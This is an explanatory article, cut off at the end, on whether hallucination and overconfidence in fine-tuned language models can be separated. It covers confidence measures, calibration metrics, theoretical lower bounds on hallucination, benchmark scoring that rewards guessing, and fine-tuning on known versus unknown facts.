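# Hallucination and overconfidence in fine-tuned language models: whether they can be separated, and how overtraining ties them together

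## What counts as an error, and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Many people now look up facts using chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that run on these models. A model can give a false answer that looks like any other answer, which is commonly called hallucination. It can also be overconfident, meaning that it assigns more confidence to its answers than its accuracy justifies. For example, a model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

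Hallucination and overconfidence are easy to confuse because they often occur together, and the most harmful errors are both false and confident. The remedy depends on whether they can be separated. If a model's confidence can change while its answers stay the same, a developer can correct overconfidence without teaching the model new facts. If the same training steps produce both, the developer probably has to change the training.

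A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two candidate tokens, the probabilities depend only on the gap between their logits, called the logit margin. A margin of 0 gives each token 50%, a margin of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring token 70%, and a margin of 2.94 gives it 95%.

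### The stages of training

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge corpus. As OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), no statement in that corpus is labeled true or false, and the model is trained only on examples of fluent text. The resulting base model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. All of this later training is called post-training.

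Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers supply questions with example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. One pass through the examples is an epoch. The procedure is the same whether the model could already produce the fact in an example or the fact is new to it, but much of the evidence about fine-tuning depends on that difference.

Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model judges which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without using a reward model.

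Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits mathematics and code, where an automatic check can determine whether an answer is right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes its most common form, GRPO. The model produces a group of answers to one question, the check gives each a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right and each right answer gets a reward of 1, the right ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward does not depend on confidence, so a wrong answer at 99% confidence gets the same zero as a wrong answer at 30%.

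*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, but many released models stop earlier or mix the steps. "Instruction-tuned" loosely describes a model that has had SFT and, usually, some preference training.

### Definitions of hallucination

The simplest definition of hallucination is Merriam-Webster's, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) adopts: "a plausible but false or misleading response". This definition excludes gibberish and requires checking the answer against the world, but it does not consider confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is less consistent about whether confidence matters. Its abstract refers to "plausible yet incorrect statements" and its introduction to "overconfident, plausible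 falsehoods". OpenAI's own summary of the work defines the term once with the word "confidently" and once without. Another common definition counts any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination. Under that definition, a model that repeats an error from its training text is not hallucinating.

Research on fine-tuning often needs a narrower definition of hallucination, because it studies the effects of training. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. To find those questions, they ask the model each one several times, with a different random set of worked examples in the prompt each time. They label a fact "HighlyKnown" if the model always gets it right and "Unknown" if it never does,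 and their main experiments drop the cases in between. This definition isolates the damage done by training, but it leaves out every false answer the model would have given anyway, so a model can score zero and still get most questions wrong.

What counts as known also depends on the test. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrased each question 30 ways, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and treated the knowledge as accessible if any variant produced the right answer. They call an error a semantic illusion if some variant corrects it and a confabulation if none does. A fact that the model gets right in only one of thirty phrasings is accessible by this standard but far from HighlyKnown. The labels settle after about ten paraphrases, though additional ones can still turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, never the reverse.

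Another family of definitions brings in abstention, the option of answering "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, defines its hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The Artificial Analysis formula leaves out right answers and gives the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. OpenAI reported results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%; the older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Their error rates are 26% and 75% of all questions, but 33% and 99% by this formula, assuming no partial answers. If gpt-5-thinking-mini learned the answers to half the questions on which it now abstains, and nothing else changed, it would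 be wrong exactly as often as before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 33% to 50%. The rate describes only what a model does when it lacks the answer, so it should be reported alongside accuracy, as it is on the Artificial Analysis benchmark.

These definitions don't depend on how sure the model was, but many others do. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes hallucinations as incorrect statements made "with a highly confident tone", and Kim and colleagues want the field to adopt "confident incorrectness" as the strict meaning. They argue that a warning prompts users to check an answer, so a single error rate hides the more dangerous errors, which come without a warning. When they re-tested 14 published methods on two models, the detectors flagged openly uncertain responses more often than the confident errors they were supposed to catch. They also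 audited papers from five leading venues with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work.

Counting the two groups separately seems right, but defining hallucination as "confident incorrectness" settles in advance whether false answers and undue certainty are one fault. Under that definition, a model that adds "I'm not sure, but" to each of its false answers has stopped hallucinating, even though it gives just as many false answers. No experiment could find a hallucination without confidence, because the definition rules that out. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) instead defines a hallucination as an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output, and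 treats a confident-sounding answer that training has drawn out of an uncertain language model as a separate kind of error. This keeps the two faults apart, but it requires establishing what model of the world lies behind an answer, which the answer alone may not reveal.

The dictionary definition of hallucination is broader than the ones some studies use, and it leaves open whether hallucination can be separated from overconfidence. Below, "hallucination" means a plausible but false factual claim that a model gives as its answer, with any level of confidence, except where a study defines it more narrowly.

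### Three ways to read confidence

Papers also differ on what counts as "confident". Kim and colleagues call a response confident if its text expresses no doubt, while Huang and colleagues call it confident if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.95. A response can meet the first definition but not the second. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. None of the answers expressed doubt, so each counts as confident by its wording. But the model is very unlikely to have given any of them a probability of 0.95, because its answer changed every time.

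Token probabilities are the most direct source. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

The product of the token probabilities is lower for long answers simply because they are long, so many researchers take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean per token. A four-token answer with a probability of 0.95 on each token has a product of 0.81 but a geometric mean of 0.95. Ma and colleagues use the product, while Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean and apply their 0.95 threshold for a "confident" error to it. In multiple-choice tests, researchers can avoid the length problem by reading the probability of the letter A, B, C or D.

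Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. The model may state a percentage, or pick from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high", which the experimenter converts to numbers. A hybrid method, P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and measures the probability the model gives to the token "true". These methods can give very different results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) applied all three to the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 with P(True), 0.35 with phrases and 0.46 with percentages. The paper also confirmed that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than base models. When instruction-tuned models were shown an answer as their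 own, their confidence in it was higher than when the same answer was presented as the user's, by an average of 16 points with P(True) and 27 points with phrases.

Researchers can measure confidence without access to the model's internals by asking the same question repeatedly, say ten times, and taking the share of samples that give the same answer. This takes ten times the computation and measures confidence only in steps of a tenth. If the answers are free text, someone must also decide which wordings mean the same thing.

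In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) add hedging and refusal to the list of confidence signals because these are what users see. They warn that good calibration on one signal does not imply good calibration on another. A claim that training "made the model overconfident" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

### Calibration and discrimination

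Given a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether it was right, the next step is to compare them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the version that most later work follows. A model has perfect calibration if, for every level p, answers held at confidence p are right with probability p. Real data never contain enough answers at exactly 0.83, so researchers sort answers into M bins by confidence, often ten, and compute the expected calibration error:

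ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, measures overconfidence. Ma and colleagues also report a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

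Discrimination is a different property: whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC:

AUROC = P(confidence of a random right answer > confidence of a random wrong answer)

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Three hypothetical models show how much the measures can differ. Each answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Model B gives every answer 0.95. Model C gives 0.90 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.50 to the other 50, of which 25 are right.

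| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average log loss | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Wrong answers at 0.95 or above | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It is much higher for confident errors, so each of B's 30 mistakes has a loss of 3.0, against 1.2 for each of A's. C's AUROC is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counted as half. Its 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 74%.

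A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same case to argue that calibration describes a set of answers as a whole and doesn't identify which ones are wrong. A user who wants to send doubtful answers to a human checker must send all of A's answers or none. With C, the user can accept the 50 answers at 0.90 and face 5 errors instead of 30.

A confident error doesn't prove overconfidence either. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 0.95 confidence to each of 1,000 answers, about 50 will be wrong, all of them confident errors. B stands out because of how many confident errors it makes.

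Researchers disagree on whether ranking or calibration matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated percentages and agreement counts have unreliable scales even when they rank answers sensibly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense find AUROC less useful in deployment, where someone has to take the number at face value. Both have a point, but poor ranking and poor calibration are not equally hard to fix.

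### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues studied image and document classifiers and found many of them overconfident. To correct this, they divided all of a model's logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They chose T by minimising log loss on held-out examples. In one 110-layer image classifier, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Model B's confidence of 0.95 between two options corresponds to a logit margin of 2.94. Dividing the logits by about 3.5 reduces the margin to 0.85 and the confidence to 0.70, so B now matches model A. Its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0 and its log loss from 0.93 to 0.61. The larger logit is still the larger one after division, so B's top answers don't change and the same 30 are wrong. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) restates the general result that temperature scaling never changes a classifier's accuracy.

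With two options, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking by confidence unchanged, because confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−margin/T)), which rises with the margin at any temperature. No choice of T turns B into C. With three or more options, the ranking can change. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which one input has higher confidence than another at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but lower confidence at T = 3 (0.411 against 0.428), though such reversals require finely tuned logits. The practical effect is small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested temperature scaling on three image classifiers. ECE improved each time, but the models' ability to set aside their likely errors barely changed. Averaging five separately trained networks did improve that ability, because it reorders the answers. Their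 main experiments did not use language models, but the algebra is the same.

Confidence scores with the wrong scale are therefore easy to fix with access to the logits and a set of held-out questions with known answers, but fixing a poor ranking requires new information about which answers are wrong.

### What "separable" can mean

Whether hallucination and overconfidence are separable is really three questions, and each has its own measurement.

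Hallucination and overconfidence can be measured separately. In the example, A and B make the same 30 errors and differ only in confidence. Separating the two requires an error rate that ignores confidence, reported next to average confidence or ECE. Huang and colleagues do something similar with a four-way grid that sorts answers by whether they are right and whether confidence reaches 0.95. The grid is more informative than a count of confident errors alone, because that count rises both when a model gets more questions wrong and when it gets the same questions wrong with higher probabilities.

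Another question is whether training can change one without the other. Answering it requires asking a model the same questions before and after a stage of training, and reporting accuracy and average confidence separately. Temperature scaling cannot answer it because it adjusts a finished model. ECE is not enough because it depends on accuracy. If B learned ten more answers, its ECE would drop from 0.25 to 0.15 even though its confidence stayed at 0.95. Ma and colleagues raise this problem for reinforcement learning, where accuracy usually climbs during training.

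AUROC, compared before and after training, measures whether a model's confidence still separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Overconfidence alone doesn't show whether it does. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models that checked text for hallucinations were overconfident on average, but their confidence still carried some information about which verdicts were correct. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence and the model for only 15%, so figures from different test sets are hard to compare. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of two code-writing models. Instruction tuning made both more certain about programs that failed. OpenCoder's certainty became no better at separating working programs from failing ones, while DeepSeek-Coder's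 improved from worse than chance to an AUROC of about 0.57.

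## Why a well-calibrated model still makes things up

Model A in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated and still got 30 of its 100 questions wrong. A well-calibrated model can make any number of errors, as long as its confidence is low enough. Kalai and Vempala went further in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proving that a pretrained model must make false statements at a certain minimum rate to be calibrated, so a lower rate means worse calibration. But the proof uses "calibration" in an unusual sense, and much of the apparent conflict between reducing hallucination and avoiding overconfidence depends on that definition.

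### Facts that appear only once

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts. The paper's example is a post about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. Reading a thousand such posts doesn't help anyone work out what the next person ate. The proof leaves out facts of arithmetic, because a model that has learned the rules can work out an inequality it has never seen.

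If we remove a random post from the training data, the chance that its fact appears nowhere in the rest is the share of posts whose fact occurs exactly once. That share, called the Good–Turing estimate, is therefore a good estimate of how often the next post from the same source will contain a fact missing from the training data. If it is 20%, a model that imitates the source faithfully has to put about 20% of its probability on statements that aren't in its training data. Far more of these statements are false than true, since for every lunch a person ate there are thousands they didn't eat. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

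In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

H is the hallucination rate, MF is the share of facts seen exactly once (the "monofact" rate), and Mis is the model's miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. There are at most e^(−s) true statements for every false one, and n is the number of training documents. With a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms total less than 0.01 at 99% certainty. If 20% of facts are seen exactly once and miscalibration is 0, the model must hallucinate in at least about 19% of its statements. If miscalibration is 0.1, the minimum drops to about 9%.

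At a miscalibration of 0.2, the bound no longer rules out a model that never hallucinates. For example, a program that recites training documents at random states no falsehoods, but it gives no probability to the 20% of facts it hasn't seen, so its miscalibration is at least 0.2. A calibrated model also doesn't have to hallucinate much more than the bound requires. Kalai and Vempala constructed a calibrated model that, in this example, would pick a training fact 80% of the time and a random unseen statement 20% of the time. Its hallucination rate is at most 20%, though it would be useless as a language model.

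The bound is only a minimum for the hallucination rate, and miscalibration doesn't always reduce hallucination. Suppose the source would give unseen statements 20% of its probability. One model gives them 10%, another gives them 30%, and both have a miscalibration of 0.1. The bound is the same for both models, but the second will hallucinate almost three times as often.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, call this share of probability the innovation rate. They prove that the hallucination rate is almost as high, whether or not the model is calibrated. In their framework, giving up calibration helps only if it takes probability away from unseen statements, and only a model that never says anything new avoids hallucination entirely. Their result needs fewer assumptions than the version above, but it is weak when restated in terms of missing facts, because the missing share is then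 divided by roughly the number of facts in the world. With a million facts, a missing share of 20% shrinks to 0.00002%, which shows little more than that some hallucination occurs.

Das and Srivastava also trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new text in the output closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, which is closer to spotting gibberish than to checking facts.

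The original proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent draws from a world that doesn't change, and that the model writes without a prompt. Real training data contain errors and real users ask awkward questions, so relaxing some of these assumptions should raise the error rate. The proof also assumes regularity, which is more questionable. In its simplest form, regularity means that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training data. But if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and guess better than this assumption allows. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this, and also that documents with several facts might lower the minimum error rate.

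The bound also doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Publishers and authors list a real article in many places, so few titles should appear only once in a large corpus, and the minimum hallucination rate should be low. Models still invented references, perhaps because they have limited capacity and must store titles alongside everything else they have learned.

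### Calibrated statements and calibrated answers

In the bound, a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with probability z have, on average, probability z in the source of its training text. For example, posts about lunch that each make up one in a million of the model's outputs should, on average, each make up one in a million real posts. This definition compares the frequencies of statements in two bodies of text, and does not involve the model's confidence that its answer to a question is right. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice exam got worse after reinforcement learning. It treats this as consistent with the theory, but notes that the exam measures a different kind of calibration.

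Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person who never appears in its training data. A model that has learned only how dates are distributed might give each day a probability of 1/365. If it samples an answer, it will be right one time in 365 on average. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is calibrated in the ordinary sense. Nearly every answer is a hallucination, yet the model isn't overconfident. The user sees the date but not the probability. Kalai and colleagues point out that stating the probability would produce odd sentences, such as one that gives a birthday as "1/365 certain".

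Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen a person's birthday. It no longer hallucinates about these people, but it is miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because the training text gives a date where the model declines to. The confidence it attaches to its remaining answers can still be exactly right. Abstention therefore reduces hallucination by making the model imitate the training text less closely, and this doesn't require overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues also point to abstention when they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

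### How overconfidence can reduce errors

There is, however, a simple case in which overconfidence in the ordinary sense does reduce errors. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and its top option is right 70% of the time. Instead of always giving the top option, it samples, choosing each option as often as its probability dictates. If the top option has probability q, the share of right answers is

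0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

Each 10-point increase in the top option's probability raises accuracy by 4 points, even above the 70% that the model's record justifies.

| Probability of the top option | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers that are right | 58% | 68% | 70% |
| Wrong answers from the top option | 21% | 28.5% | 30% |
| Wrong answers from the second option | 21% | 3.5% | 0% |
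| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Suppose a calibrated model gives one option a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. It samples the second option 30% of the time, and that option is usually wrong. If the first option's probability rises to 0.95 but it is right no more often, the model samples the second option only 5% of the time, and total errors fall from 42% to 32%. But errors made with 0.95 confidence rise from none to 28.5% of all answers, so most of the remaining errors are confident.

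The gain disappears if the model always gives its top option. It is then right 70% of the time at any value of q above one half, and it can report a calibrated probability of 0.70. A developer can therefore get the extra accuracy by changing how the model picks its answer, without changing its probabilities. This is harder with long answers, because picking the likeliest token at each step doesn't always produce the likeliest answer. The gain also depends on the top option being right more often than not. If the top option is right only 40% of the time, raising its probability from 0.70 to 0.95 cuts accuracy from 46% to 41%.

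### Repeating some of the training examples

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested both parts of the Kalai–Vempala bound by varying the share of facts seen only once and by deliberately miscalibrating models. To vary that share, they drew the number of copies of each fact from a long-tailed Pareto distribution and changed its shape, which took the data from heavy repetition to almost none.

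The first experiments used n-gram models trained on film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it mixed details from different films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. A calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%, but these models could stay lower because their miscalibration also increased with the share of once-seen facts.

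Miao and Kearns added miscalibration without changing that share by giving extra weight to some of the training records. Adding weight to 312 records, about 6%, halved hallucination in some cases. Adding the same weight to every record had no effect, because the extra counts cancelled out when the model converted them to probabilities. However, the paper is inconsistent about this experiment, because the methods section describes hallucination as rising at first when more records get extra weight, while the results emphasise the fall.

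Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small neural language models on invented biographies, with 10,000 training examples in each run. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The best-known result comes from T5-Small, with 27.65% of facts seen once. After two-thirds of the training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

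The timing of the repetition mattered, and in two models late repetition raised hallucination. The table gives the change in the hallucination rate.

| Model | Late repetition | Early repetition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | fell | little change | little change |
| T5-Large | fell | little change | little change |
| GPT2-Medium | rose | fell 8–10% | little change |
| GPT2-Large | rose | fell 8–10% | little change |

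The T5 models use one network component to read the input and another to write the output. GPT-2 uses a single component for both, as do most current chatbots. For single-component models, the evidence suggests a modest benefit from early repetition, and the 40% figure is a poor guide. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference in design explains the reversal, but they didn't test this directly.

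The introduction describes the reduction in hallucination as statistically significant in 6 of 8 configurations. The test reported in the results instead examined whether repetition changed the distribution of miscalibration across probability levels. It did, except where the "repetition" factor was 1. This confirms that the intervention made the models miscalibrated, but it doesn't establish that hallucination fell in six configurations.

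Accuracy also suffered, although the paper describes it as unharmed. The researchers measured it separately by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is", and checking the most likely completion. After the repetition began, the error rate on these prompts settled near its earlier level, while in the run without repetition it kept falling. The model with fewer hallucinations had therefore not learned some facts that it would have learned without the repetition.

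In Miao and Kearns's experiment, hallucination means false statements in text that the model writes unprompted. A model can do well on that measure by writing mostly about people whose biographies it has seen many times. Miao and Kearns explain their result in much the same way, saying that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it samples less often from the uncertain ones. They also warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts too readily. This improvement does little for a user who asks about a person whose biography was not repeated. Miao and Kearns also repeated only a chosen 5% of examples, whereas multi-epoch fine-tuning repeats all of them.

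The experiments provide good evidence for the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. They also show that deliberately miscalibrating a model can reduce hallucination or increase it, depending on the model and the timing.

### Why generating is harder than judging

The Kalai–Vempala proof does not include prompts or allow a model to decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* added both, and was later published in a journal as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Its argument compares writing a statement with judging one.

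Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training source and half are random plausible falsehoods. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − gap

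where |V| is the number of valid statements. To find the gap, take all the statements above the threshold and compare the total probability the model gives them with their total probability in the source.

Birthdays show where the factor of 2 comes from. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the threshold is 1/364. If the model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly, the true date gets 1/365, just under the threshold, so the model labels it invalid. Suppose 20% of the true statements in the test concern such people. True statements make up half the test, so the model misclassifies 10% of all items. Doubling this gives 20% again.

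Pretraining tends to make the gap small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much probability in total, scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, and training pushes the model toward such improvements. A small gap is a weak condition because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it.

For arbitrary facts, the new result again makes the share of facts seen once in training the approximate minimum hallucination rate, now with prompts and abstentions included. The new bound is also much more useful for birthdays. At 99% certainty, the original bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82. If the once-seen share is 20%, that leaves no positive minimum. The corresponding term in the new bound is only 2/364, so with the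 same share, 100 million training examples and a calibration gap of 0, the minimum is about 18%. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the model still learns to give dates as often as the text does.

The comparison with judging also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it came earlier. If the two cases are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

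These bounds don't apply to every system that produces language. Kalai and colleagues note that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a table of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The bounds explain why pretraining leads to false statements, but not why these survive later training, which doesn't have to match the training text.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

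Kalai and colleagues partly blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a wild guess is worth making. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained falsehoods.

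A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that answers with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)L points.

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold t of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists 2 points for 75%, which the journal version corrects.) Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

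The three hypothetical models from the previous section have the same accuracy but score differently with a threshold of 75%. Model A, with 0.70 confidence throughout, always abstains and scores 0. Model B, with 0.95 throughout, answers everything and scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, which is 20 points below A because of its overconfidence. Model C answers only the 50 questions on which it has 0.90 confidence and scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30.

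The journal version gives a real example, again from SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. o4-mini was more accurate, but subtracting just 0.09 points per error puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini also had the higher accuracy, at 21.8% against 20.2%. The instruction did not change the model itself, but GPT-5-mini's error rate more than tripled, to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined to answer.

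Kalai and colleagues also argue that tests should state their penalties in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if it judged that they disagreed. When the question didn't state a scoring rule, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question did state the rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, though, the models used the comparison to choose the better answer instead of abstaining, so that gain came from a somewhat different method.

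The same experiment showed how overconfident these models were. Without the extra step, all four had negative scores when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The argument that scoring sustains hallucination is plausible but incomplete. The mathematics shows that guessing maximises accuracy, and the experiment shows that accuracy can make a useful method look bad, but neither tests whether training a model under a different scoring rule changes how much it hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits. Real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, and sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining ignores partial errors and hedged answers. Web search would not remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

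In a 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala argued that scoring "I don't know" like an error also destroys calibration. The sampling example shows how this can happen. If the top option is right 70% of the time and the model picks it with probability q, the expected score is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. Training on that score therefore pushes q toward 1, even though the top option is wrong 30% of the time.

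Even with a penalty for errors, a model scores best on average by giving a probability of 1 to whichever choice has the highest expected score. The penalty can make abstaining the better choice when the top answer is too unreliable, but it doesn't make the probabilities of the answers the model still gives accurate. Log loss does reward accurate probabilities. If the top answer is correct 70% of the time, log loss is lowest on average when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.70. Some reinforcement learning methods score a model's stated confidence for a similar reason.

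## Fine-tuning on new facts and on familiar ones

Supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss and treats every example answer as right, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Training can only make the model more certain of an answer it already gives, but it has to change the answer when the fact is new. Studies that separate these two kinds of example suggest that new facts cause errors and familiar ones cause overconfidence. The two findings come from different experiments and are less consistent with each other than they first appear, which weakens the evidence that training can move errors and confidence in opposite directions.

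### How researchers sort facts into known and unknown

The sorting method comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?". They put each question in ten prompts, each with four random worked examples of the same type. For each prompt, they recorded 16 sampled answers and the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to define four categories.

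| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none right | some right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

The Unknown label held up well. However they fine-tuned the model, it answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

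### When the errors appear

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They compared the model at the epoch when its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, with the model at epoch 50, when it reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered facts not in the training set. The model always gave an answer, so whenever it lost a correct answer, it gave a false one instead.

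The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. By epoch 50, including them lowered accuracy substantially. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point but only 55.8% at epoch 50, while a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts went from 98.7% to 98.4%.

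A simple regression summarises the pattern:

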